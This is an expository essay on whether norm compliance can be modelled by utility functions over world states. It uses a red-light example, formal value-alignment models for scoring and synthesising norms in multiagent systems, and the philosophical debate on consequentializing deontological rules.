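# Utility functions over world states as a basis for norm compliance

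## What it means to judge a norm by the states it leads to

A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids something for some agents under some conditions. Traffic laws and the custom of queuing are both norms. An agent deciding whether to follow a norm can rank the states of the world that its available actions would lead to, then choose the action that leads to the best one. Decision theorists write such a ranking as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to states the agent prefers. Alternatively, the agent can check whether the norm requires, permits or forbids the action itself. The two approaches often lead to the same action, so it is hard to tell which one a person is using.

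Judging a norm by the states it leads to and simply following it can give different answers when breaking the norm appears to harm nobody. Suppose a driver reaches a red light at one in the morning. The road is empty in every direction, there is no camera, and the light will stay red for another minute. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Failure to yield right of way* gives a typical wording of the norm: a vehicle facing a red light must stop before the crosswalk and remain stopped until a green light or other signal permits it to go. The norm also permits a driver who has stopped to turn right with caution.

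### States, actions and trajectories

A world state is a description of how things are at one moment. Here the car is at the line, the light is red, the junction is empty and the clock reads 1:00. The driver can wait or go, and either action takes her from this state to another, a step called a transition. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring an agent's values from its preferences and behaviour, uses the standard notation: a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. If the driver goes, T assigns nearly all the probability to her being safely through the junction at 1:00, and the tiny remainder to her hitting a cyclist she failed to see. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions,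 ((s₀, a₀), …, (sₙ, aₙ)).

Norm compliance means acting as an applicable norm requires, whatever the motive. A driver who waits because she likes the song on the radio complies as fully as one who waits out of respect for the law.

A world state does not include how it came about. For example, a car could be standing in the middle of a junction under a red light because its driver ignored the signal, or because its driver entered on green and stalled. The state is the same in both cases, but only the first driver broke the norm. Adding history to the state, such as a record of every light the driver has passed, could distinguish the two cases, but the state would then contain part of the trajectory.

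### What the driver's preferences can range over

Take first a driver who cares only about the states she reaches, so that her utility function is u(s). She can't be certain which state that will be, and has to weigh a near-certain small gain against a remote disaster. Expected utility is the usual way to do this: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Some invented figures will show how it works. Being through the junction at 1:00 has utility 0, being through it a minute later has utility −1, and a collision has utility −1,000,000. If waiting carries no risk and going carries a collision risk of p, then

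EU(wait) = −1

EU(go) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−1,000,000)

If p is one in ten million, going has an expected utility of −0.1 and she drives on. If p is one in a hundred thousand, the expected utility is −10 and she waits. The break-even risk is one in a million. The norm is not part of this calculation and can matter only through its effects, for example because a violation might bring a fine, or because drivers on the other road have a green light and rely on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats norms the same way. Its model has no explicit norms, but their effects can enter through the description of how the world moves from state to state.

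A driver with a utility function u(s, a) also cares about what she does. If she has a penalty of 5 for entering a junction on red, going now has an expected utility of −5.1, so she waits out the minute, although she would go if the wait were ten minutes. Her preference is act-based, meaning that it can depend on the act even when the resulting states are the same. Suppose a level crossing further on will hold her until 1:10 whether or not she runs the light. Leaving aside the collision risk, a driver with u(s) who looks only at where she ends up has no reason to prefer either action, while a driver with u(s, a) still prefers to wait. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) calls this sort of thing "process significance", meaning that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who chooses. For example, someone might mind running the light herself but not mind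 getting home equally early as a passenger of someone who ran it.

Preferences can also range over whole trajectories, with u(τ) as the utility of trajectory τ. Earlier conduct can then change the weight of later conduct, so a second violation in one night could count for far more than the first. The 2026 paper uses a narrower version, in which the alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of a reward for each state-action pair along it. With such a sum, running a red light lowers the total by the same amount each time, unless the state includes a count of earlier violations.

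Finally, the driver may have no utility function for the matter, only a set of permitted actions. At this light the set contains waiting and, after a stop, turning right, but not driving straight on. Since the set has no numbers attached, no length of wait can outweigh the prohibition. The set also doesn't rank waiting against turning right, so she needs some further basis for choosing between them. If she picks the permitted action with the highest utility, the norm acts as a side constraint, a limit on what she may do that is not itself a quantity to be maximised.

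The four drivers differ most clearly when the wait gets longer. The table keeps the collision risk at one in ten million.

| What the evaluation ranges over | Assumption about the driver | One-minute wait | One-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, u(s) | Cares about time and collisions | Goes | Goes |
| State and action, u(s, a) | Also loses 5 for entering on red | Waits | Goes |
| Trajectory, u(τ) | Loses 5 for a first violation that night, 100 for a second | Waits | Goes if it is her first violation, waits if it is her second |
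| Permitted actions | Going straight on is outside the set | Waits | Waits |

Real cases are harder to classify. In The Daily Universe's *Student opinions differ over running red lights* (2003), a police lieutenant in Provo, Utah, described waiting several minutes at a red light because his motorcycle would not trip the sensor, then going through when he saw that it was safe. Either a finite penalty for running a red light or an unstated exception in the norm for lights that don't change would explain this. His account counts against the exception, since he said he had violated the law and would have accepted responsibility if stopped.

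### What counts as an outcome

Why should anyone's preferences fit an expected utility calculation in the first place? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on such preferences:

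- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

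An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u on the outcomes represents her as maximising expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Its numbers carry more information than the order of her preferences. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a choice about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0 and staying dry without an umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

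The theorem's only assumption about the outcomes is that they form a finite set. They may be arrival times, or items such as "home at 1:00, having run a red light" and "home at 1:01, having waited". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an outcome might include the act itself and details such as the agent's identity and motives. So a driver who cares about the act of running a light can satisfy all four conditions, and arguing from the theorem to a utility function over world states requires a further premise about what agents do or should care about.

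Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, which many later writers follow, uses the word "state" differently. Savage meant the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether an unlit cyclist is approaching. A world state in the sense used here is closer to what Savage called an outcome.

### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Rules and institutions can also be evaluated this way, by the consequences of adopting them, as the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020) explains. An act consequentialist at the red light asks what will happen if she goes. A rule consequentialist asks which rule about red lights would have the best consequences, and judges the act by that rule.

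Deontology is the view that rightness depends at least partly on something other than consequences, such as a duty or a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* uses a promise to show how this differs from consequentialism. A classic utilitarian, who counts only the resulting happiness and suffering, thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on people. A deontologist can think it is wrong because the promise was made. A deontologist need not conclude that the driver should wait, since they may doubt that there is any duty to obey a traffic signal on an empty road.

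Sources differ on whether an act's consequences include the act itself. The Stanford entry contrasts consequences with the intrinsic nature of the act, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts everything the action brings about, "including the action itself". On the wider definition, a person who thinks running red lights is bad in itself can still be a consequentialist. Being a consequentialist is also different from having a utility function. A page on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as intended, reports arguments that someone can judge actions by their consequences without meeting von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that a utility function can implement a moral theory similar to deontology.

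### Adoption, compliance and process

People who argue about the red light are often answering different questions. A legislature decides which norm to adopt, while the driver decides whether to comply with the norm already in force. A psychologist may want to know what process leads her to comply, if she does.

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) used punishment to distinguish justifying the adoption of a rule from justifying its application in a particular case. A son asks his father why J is in jail, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects good people from bad ones. The first answer gives the kind of reason a judge considers, which is what the accused did, and the second gives the kind a legislator considers, which is the future effects of having the institution.

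Rawls used the distinction against the charge that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man whenever that would deter a wave of cruel crimes. He asked who would have the authority to order the hanging, and imagined an institution, "telishment", whose officials may condemn the innocent when they think it serves society. The officials would be hard to control, and citizens could never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian justification for such an institution was most unlikely. The same method applies to a rule such as "stop at red unless you judge the road to be empty", which should be judged by how things would go if everybody followed it, including tired drivers and drivers who overlook cyclists. The verdict is much less obvious in this case, because a driver's discretion is far less dangerous than an official's.

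Evidence on whether to adopt a norm is therefore evidence about its effects. This would include accident figures from places with different rules, and formal models such as the one in *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), which scores a norm by how preferences change, on average, over the transitions that occur under it. Philosophical argument is also needed to decide which states are better.

This doesn't settle whether to comply, because a norm with good effects overall can have a bad effect in one case, and the driver on the empty road may be facing such a case. Some of the reasons people give for stopping anyway concern the states that result, and others don't. The Provo lieutenant advised drivers to always obey so they don't fall into bad habits. A reader commenting on The Society Pages' *Three in the morning, Dad, good citizen* explained that nobody judges every situation correctly, especially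 in fog or when tired, so a habit of stopping protects people when they wrongly believe the road is clear. That reason is state-based, although it concerns states well beyond tonight's. In Ohr Somayach's *Traffic Theology*, a rabbinic authority in Jerusalem, asked about crossing at red with no cars coming, gives two grounds for obeying traffic laws. The first is that the law of the land prevails, and the second is that children might copy the behaviour and put others in danger. Only the first would apply if nobody could be watching.

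Whether the driver should comply is mostly a philosophical question. Formal results help by showing which sets of preferences are consistent, while data on behaviour are only indirectly relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices, but this doesn't settle whether people should choose by it.

A theory of right action need not describe how agents come to comply with a norm, which is an empirical matter. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which determines what an agent ought to do, from a decision procedure, which the agent uses to choose. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* makes the corresponding point that rational agents merely act as if they maximise expected utility and may not have the concept. For example, the behaviour of a driver who brakes by reflex could fit a utility function.

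Elster (2012), in *Social Norms*, makes the stronger claim that action guided by social norms "is not outcome-oriented". The simplest norms in his account have the form "Do X", and others are conditional, such as "If others do Y, then do X" and "If it would be good if all did X, then do X". The last form does refer to good results, but they are the results of everyone doing X, and the driver can follow it without considering what her own stop will achieve.

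Choice experiments with money at stake, utility models fitted to choices, and studies of how people reason about rules all bear on Elster's claim. Experiments with artificial agents show what happens when a designer builds in a given process, but not whether people use that process. A single observed stop at a red light is weak evidence of why the driver stopped. She may have overestimated the risk of a collision, disliked running lights, or never considered going. Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations, as in a laboratory traffic-light task where waiting costs participants money and no one can get hurt. Even then, a utility function could fit the choices of a participant who calculated nothing, so researchers also need evidence of how people reason and justify their choices.

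## A formal model that scores norms by world states

Judging a norm by the states it leads to requires specifying how good those states are and how the norm changes which of them occur. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) do both in *Value alignment* and give each norm a single number. They had software agents in regulated online environments in mind, but the mathematics applies equally well to taxes or traffic lights.

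The model is explicitly consequentialist. It defines the worth of a value by the outcomes of the actions that accord with it, so an agent can use a value to compare two states of the world and then decide which of two actions is better. It treats norms as a social means of encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour through positive and negative incentives.

### From transitions to a score

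The model represents the world as a labelled transition system (S, A, T). S and A are the sets of states and actions, as before. T lists the possible transitions, each labelled with the action that causes it, and contains no probabilities.

A value is a preference between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a particular agent prefers s′ to s according to a particular value. Someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from a state where women earn less to one where pay is equal. Sierra and colleagues want the number to depend only on properties relevant to the value. For gender equality, these would include parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. They leave the method for calculating the number from these properties to future work.

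This definition is looser than a utility function. It would allow an agent to prefer s₂ to s₁, s₃ to s₂ and s₁ to s₃, which no assignment of utilities to the three states can reproduce. The values of Prf are utility differences only if Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s) for some function u.

A norm is a formula that gives the conditions under which an agent can or cannot perform an action, and what follows from that action. Without income tax, a worker who has x before payday has x + salary afterward. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the worker has x + 0.8 × salary instead, so the norm has replaced one transition with another. Sierra and colleagues call the world that results from all such replacements a normative world.

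The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference over all the transitions on all the paths, or trajectories, through the normative world:

Algn(n, v) = [Σₚ Σ_d Prf(start of d, end of d)] / [Σₚ length(p)]

Here p ranges over the paths and d over the transitions in each path. A positive result means that the state of the world improves on average under the norm, as measured by that value. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's gives their relative alignment.

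Nobody can list every path in a world of any size. Sierra and colleagues therefore propose a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples. They draw m paths, each l transitions long, and compute

Algn(n, v) ≈ [Σₚ Σ_d Prf(start of d, end of d)] / (m × l)

### Three taxes on a prisoner's dilemma

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, here called Ada and Ben, choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The state is (x, y), where x is Ada's total gain so far and y is Ben's.

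Sierra and colleagues compare three norms. The first imposes no tax. The second is an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The last takes a third of every gain.

Their first measure of equality uses the gap between the players as a share of the richer player's total:

I(s) = |x − y| / max{x, y}

Prf(s, s′) = I(s) − I(s′)

I(s) is 0 when the players have the same amount and 1 when one of them has everything. Suppose both cooperate in the first round, then Ben defects in the second while Ada keeps cooperating.

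| Norm | After mutual cooperation | After Ben defects | Prf for Ben's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) | (6, 15) | −9/15 = −0.600 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | −4/7 ≈ −0.571 |
| One-third tax | (4, 4) | (4, 10) | −6/10 = −0.600 |

The incremental tax harms equality the least. The one-third tax scores the same as no tax because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion.

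Sierra and colleagues found the same ordering when they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. In the four set-ups where one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the incremental tax ranked first on this measure and the other two norms tied. They also tried three measures that take the player's own gain into account. On the two that combine own gain with equality, the incremental tax ranked first when Ben always defected, and all three norms tied otherwise. On the purely selfish measure, no tax always ranked first or tied for first. When both players chose at random, the norms tied on every measure. Sierra and colleagues attribute this to random play, which they say produces an egalitarian society whatever the tax.

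The equality measure is undefined at (0, 0) because it divides zero by zero, yet accumulated gains would normally start there. The paper doesn't give a start state, but the results suggest that it wasn't (0, 0). All four measures stay the same when both players' totals shrink in proportion, so if both players started at zero, the one-third tax should always tie with having no tax. But in some set-ups, having no tax scored higher than the one-third tax on the selfish measure. Either some initial wealth for each player or some special treatment of zero would explain the difference. The simplest way to fix the undefined value is to set I(0, 0) = 0.

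### Why only the first and last states count

The equality measure has a consequence that Sierra and colleagues do not discuss. Add it up along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_l:

[I(s₀) − I(s₁)] + [I(s₁) − I(s₂)] + … + [I(s_{l−1}) − I(s_l)] = I(s₀) − I(s_l)

The inequality values of the intermediate states cancel out, so if all games begin in the same state and last l rounds, a norm's alignment is the initial inequality minus the average final inequality, all divided by l. Ranking norms by this score is therefore the same as ranking them by how unequal the players end up on average. The corresponding utility function is u(s) = −I(s), where I(s) is the inequality in state s.

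Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed never to defect against a partner who is cooperating. There is no tax, and they are at (6, 6). Ada breaks the agreement, which moves them to (15, 6), and Ben breaks it in return in the next round, which moves them to (15, 15). They could have reached (15, 15) without a breach by both cooperating and then both defecting. The total is 0 either way, because Ada's breach subtracts 0.6 and Ben's adds it back. A violation that does not change the final state therefore does not lower the total, as in the earlier case of the red light before a level crossing.

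The totals for the other three measures can depend on the route, because these measures are not differences of this form. The selfish one divides Ada's gain by the larger of her old and new amounts, (x′ − x)/max{x′, x}. One of the mixed measures multiplies this fraction by 1 − I(s′), so that a gain counts for less if it leaves the players unequal. The other is half of Ada's fraction minus half of Ben's. The table gives Ada's totals for three routes from (6, 6) to (15, 15).

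| Measure | Both cooperate, then both defect | Ada breaks the agreement, then Ben | Ben breaks the agreement, then Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own gain × equality | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Own gain minus Ben's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own gain | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A measure can depend on the route without registering a violation. The selfish total is higher on the first route only because Ada's gains are spread over two rounds. If both players defected first and cooperated afterwards, it would be 0.73, although nobody breaks the agreement in either order. The product of own gain and equality comes closer to registering a violation, since it gives Ada a lower score for breaking the agreement first. The measure that subtracts Ben's gain gives 0 on all three routes, but it can vary on longer ones. If Ada breaks the agreement first, a round of mutual cooperation between the two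 breaches brings the total to −0.02, while the same round at the end leaves it at 0. This measure also doesn't match the paper's description, that Ada prefers higher personal gain only if equality is no lower, because her breach scores 0.3 even though equality falls.

A designer could make breaches count by adding a tally of them to the state.

### Weights, trade-offs and incentives

Sierra and colleagues give every path and every transition equal weight, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Equal weights can badly distort the score, as the example of the driver at the empty junction shows. If a collision scores −1 and a safe crossing 0, a norm that lets her go has two one-step paths, one for each result. Their average is −0.5, as if half of all crossings ended in a crash. Weighted by a collision risk of one in ten million, the average would be −0.0000001. Sierra and colleagues suggest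 weighting paths by probability where it is known, and perhaps giving extra weight to the distant future.

*Measuring Value Alignment*, the 2023 successor, recasts the model as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's action and chance together determine the next state. It also averages scores differently, taking the mean within each path and then the mean across paths. Suppose one path has a single step that scores −1 and another has nine steps that each score 0. The original formula gives −0.1 and the new one gives −0.5.

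The paper's example compares two norms for a self-driving car, "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe". The slow car stays in the safe state, so its norm scores 0 for safety. The fast car can go from safe to unsafe, with a penalty of 0.2, and from unsafe to an accident, with a penalty of 0.4, and its norm scores about −0.22. The example lists probabilities for these transitions, but the formula ignores them and treats all paths as equally likely. The accident also comes from driving fast in the unsafe state, which the norm doesn't call for. The authors, Barez and Torr, note that nobody has yet tested the formalism empirically.

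Trade-offs between values need a common scale. In ten rounds in which Ada always cooperates and Ben defects five times, the players end up with a combined 105 without a tax and 50 under the incremental tax, whose revenue nobody receives. A society that valued both prosperity and equality would have to weigh one against the other. Sierra and colleagues accept in a footnote that consequentialism eventually commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them.

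The method of combining scores can decide the result. Suppose Ada scores a change 1 for security and 0 for privacy, and Ben scores it 0 for security and 1 for privacy. If the group takes each person's lower score and then averages those, the change gets 0. If it first averages the scores for each value and then takes the lower average, the change gets 0.5. Using arithmetic averages throughout avoids this discrepancy, but then enough security can make up for any loss of privacy.

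The model also treats norms purely as incentives. A fine of 5 for defecting and a fee of 5 for permission to defect produce the same transitions and therefore the same score, although only the fine implies that the player did something wrong. Sierra and colleagues assume that the world changes only through events and through actions that comply with the regulations. A forbidden action therefore has no transition, so the model cannot represent someone who breaks a norm and remains answerable for it.

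The example is incomplete even as an account of incentives, because its players don't respond to them. Under the incremental tax, each player gets 3 whether both cooperate or both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. This tax does best on equality, but it removes the players' reason to cooperate. The score doesn't reflect this because it comes from players who choose at random or always make the same move.

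### Searching for the best norms

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, applied the model to the iterated prisoner's dilemma again. They later moved from scoring given norms to searching for the ones that score highest. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, also simplified the score. A function f_v gives each state a number from −1 to 1 for how far it promotes value v, and the alignment of a set of norms N is the expected value of that function in the final state:

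Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)]

This is explicitly a utility function over world states. When the starting state and number of steps are fixed, it ranks norms the same way as the equality measure but leaves out the intermediate terms, which cancel. Montes and Sierra mention that one could instead evaluate every state along the path and take the average or minimum, which would make the score depend on the route taken.

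The example is a society of 200 agents with random initial wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of the agents always try to evade tax and the rest always pay. At each step the authorities collect tax into a fund, at a rate that depends on which fifth of the wealth distribution an agent is in. The fund grows by 5%, and the authorities pay it back in shares that also depend on the agent's fifth. They catch each evader with a probability of at most one half, and collect the tax due plus a fine. Twelve numbers specify the whole system: five tax rates, five shares, the probability of detection and the fine.

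Montes and Sierra define equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. They define fairness as twice the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1. To find good norms, they used a genetic algorithm that started from 100 random settings of the twelve numbers, scored each on 500 simulated runs of ten steps, combined high-scoring settings into new ones, and repeated. They ran it separately to maximize alignment with equality, alignment with fairness, the product of the two alignments (adjusted so that two negative scores don't make a positive one), and the lower of the two.

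| Target of the search | Resulting equality | Resulting fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Norms chosen for equality alone produced an almost even distribution of wealth, with a Gini index of about 0.025. But in the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, most of the evaders ended up as the richest people. The score had no term for evasion, so this outcome did not count against the norms in the search.

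The norms chosen for fairness are odd in a different way. Their detection rate is about the same as that of the norms chosen for equality (45% against 44%), and their fines are slightly lower (56% against 61%). They push evaders down by heavily taxing the top two fifths, where undetected evaders gather, and paying the middle, where there are few. Many law-abiding citizens become poor as a result. The fairness score depends only on where evaders end up, so an evader ruined by general taxation counts the same as one fined for evading.

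The search stops once a setting scores above 0.9, so the "optimal" scores of 0.95 and 0.93 are high but have not been proven to be the highest possible.

Montes and Sierra used the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each norm contributed to a result. It is the average improvement a norm brings when the norms are added in every possible order. For equality, the tax rates scored 0.50 and the redistribution shares only 0.03, which Montes and Sierra took as support for their conjecture that collecting taxes is what narrows the distribution. However, the calculation needs a baseline to represent a norm's absence, and their baseline for redistribution is an equal share for every fifth. The shares the search found are close to equal, so replacing them with the baseline changes little, and the low figure doesn't show that redistribution is unimportant.

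The agents cannot choose whether to comply, so none of this explains why anyone does. The results concern which norms to adopt given how people will behave, and Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the mix of ways people in the population make decisions.

### Scoring norms without simulating states

A rival line of work scores norms without simulation. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) uses a function that maps each norm to the values it supports, gives each value a utility, and scores a set of norms by the sum of the utilities of the values they support. Sierra and colleagues objected that a later paper in this line took as given how much a norm supports a value. Montes and Sierra raised a similar objection, arguing that this has to be determined from the norm's outcomes.

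*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) responded by deriving the support from judgements of actions. For each value, it rates how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (a⁺) and to skip it (a⁻), each on a scale from −1 to 1. The two ratings can't both be positive or both negative. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value to degree (a⁺ − a⁻)/2. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets some fraction of the obligation's score, which the decision-maker chooses.

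They illustrate this with agents who find rubbish in their way. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and skipping it scores 0, so obliging agents to clean promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the same obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. Civility is the preferred value and has a weight of 2, while timeliness has a weight of 1, so the obligation scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all the rubbish an agent can see scores 0, and permission to kick it aside scores −1. A standard optimisation program then picks the set of norms with the highest total, excluding sets whose norms conflict or make each other redundant. In this example, it picks the obligation to clean up rubbish in the agent's way.

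This calculation does not use the final state, so a violation without lasting effects can still count. Montes and Sierra call the approach implicitly deontological, but Serramia and colleagues describe their own method as "inherently utilitarian". In the terms used here, the preferences are act-based and the method maximises their sum. A prohibition is therefore traded off against other quantities and does not act as a side constraint.

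Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to the European Values Study, a survey of attitudes across Europe, as a proof of concept. They used the values of religion and permissiveness to judge norms permitting or prohibiting divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The method recommended permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The choice of values has little effect on these results, because of how the method calculates them. Religion is weighted by the share of respondents who consider it important, and permissiveness by the share who do not. Each value's judgement of an action is the average answer of the corresponding group. The weighted sum of these judgements is therefore roughly the average answer of the whole sample. For Swedish views on adoption, it is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The recommendation follows average opinion, and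 a minority affected by the norm has no protection beyond its share of the sample.

When scores are added up, several norms that each do a little for minor values can also outscore a single norm that promotes the most important value. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, call this the problem of mediocre norms. They prefer to rank norms by the values they promote or demote, then rank sets of norms by their members, without turning either ranking into numbers. The decision-maker then does not have to invent precise degrees of promotion. But rankings carry no information about amounts, so a large benefit to a lesser value may rank below a trivial benefit to a greater one.

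Both approaches need someone to supply the value judgements. Two recent papers, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead try to learn them for whole societies, and both cite Montes and Sierra's search for norms.

People's values may also change while the norms are in force. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) define a system of people and technology as being in equilibrium when its members' values align with its norms. Such an equilibrium doesn't last, because members come and go and their values and norms change. They consider detecting misalignment an open challenge, and propose restoring equilibrium by both refining the norms and influencing members' values. Influencing values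 would be a problem for any score built on fixed preferences, because a norm could then score well by changing the values people judge it by.

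## Whether rules about actions can be rewritten as preferences over outcomes

Suppose a norm forbids solicitors to borrow from their clients' accounts. A solicitor takes £1,000 from a client's account on Monday and returns it on Friday with the interest it would have earned, and nobody notices. The account ends the week in the same state, s, as it would have if she had left it alone. A utility function on final states could rank the honest week above the dishonest one only if u(s) > u(s), which is impossible. For the same reason, Ada and Ben's breaches did not affect the equality score.

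The two weeks never end in exactly the same state, because the solicitor remembers what she did and the bank keeps a record. A utility function could give a lower number to states that contain such traces, but she would then have a reason to remove them. Wiping the bank's record would recover some of the lost utility, although she would still have borrowed the money.

### Writing the act into the outcome

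The usual repair is to change what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the whole trajectory τ, then u(τ) = −(number of forbidden loans in τ) ranks the honest week first. Philosophers call the general strategy consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a similar recipe and argues that it works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

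The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical way to rewrite rules about actions as preferences over outcomes. This method, the Footian Procedure, ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. The ranking matches the original theory's verdicts because it is constructed from them.

Often the ranking of outcomes also has to differ from person to person. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. According to commonsense morality, he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, one is better than two, and Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually respond that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other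 two break theirs. A bystander has no such responsibility and can prefer the outcome with only one broken promise.

Absolute prohibitions cause a further difficulty. Dreier suggests giving them lexical priority, meaning that any outcome without a violation ranks above any outcome with one, however good the latter is otherwise. Suppose the solicitor would rather gain £100 honestly than £50 honestly, but won't accept any chance of borrowing from a client. The continuity condition requires some lottery between "£100 honestly" and "£100 by borrowing" that is exactly as good as "£50 honestly". No such lottery exists, because any chance of borrowing makes it worse than the £50, and with no chance of borrowing it is just the honest £100, which is better. Her preferences therefore can't be represented by a von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility function. A large finite penalty for borrowing would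 make this possible, but she would then accept a small enough chance of borrowing.

### Theories that resist

Brown argues that some moral theories can't be consequentialized at all. In his model, an agent faces a finite set of possible worlds and brings one of them about by acting. A moral theory picks out which of these options are right. Brown counts the theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

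- Agent neutrality: if an option is right for one agent, it is right for any other agent who faces the same set of options.
- No moral dilemmas: every situation contains at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Brown derives a ranking from the conditions by looking at choices between two worlds. He counts world y as at least as good as world x if y is right when x is the only alternative. The ban on dilemmas makes this ranking complete and, together with dominance, makes it transitive. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

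Familiar views violate each condition. The view that Abe should keep his own promise violates agent neutrality. An absolute ban on violating rights produces a dilemma when every available act violates some right. Satisficing theories, which require only a good enough result, violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right too.

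Defenders of consequentializing have replies to the first two cases. For agent neutrality, they can rank pairs of a world and a person, so that the same world ranks differently for Abe and for Bert. Brown objects that such a ranking is never unique. Abe only compares pairs that contain Abe, so moving all of Bert's pairs up or down relative to Abe's would not change which acts are right. Brown concludes that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. The objection matters if consequentialism is a claim about one good for everybody, but it matters much less for utility functions, since decision theorists already allow each agent to have her own.

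According to the encyclopedia, Dreier finds it implausible for a theory to contain dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, while Martin Peterson would represent a dilemma as a cycle in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option is then worse than some alternative, but no utility function can represent a cycle. A utility function can still describe what an agent in a dilemma will do, because she can choose the least bad option, but it doesn't show that this option is also wrong.

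*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) objects more broadly that the strategy fails even for standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Its test is stricter than copying verdicts into a ranking, because the result must match the original verdicts and also be a substantive version of consequentialism.

### When the menu or the chooser matters

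Everyday norms can conflict with dominance too. In one of Sen's best-known examples, a dinner guest wants an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one. She takes an apple if the bowl holds two, which requires u(apple) > u(nothing), but leaves it if there is only one, which requires u(nothing) > u(apple). No utility function over what she eats satisfies both. Such menu effects also appear in experiments where people divide money.

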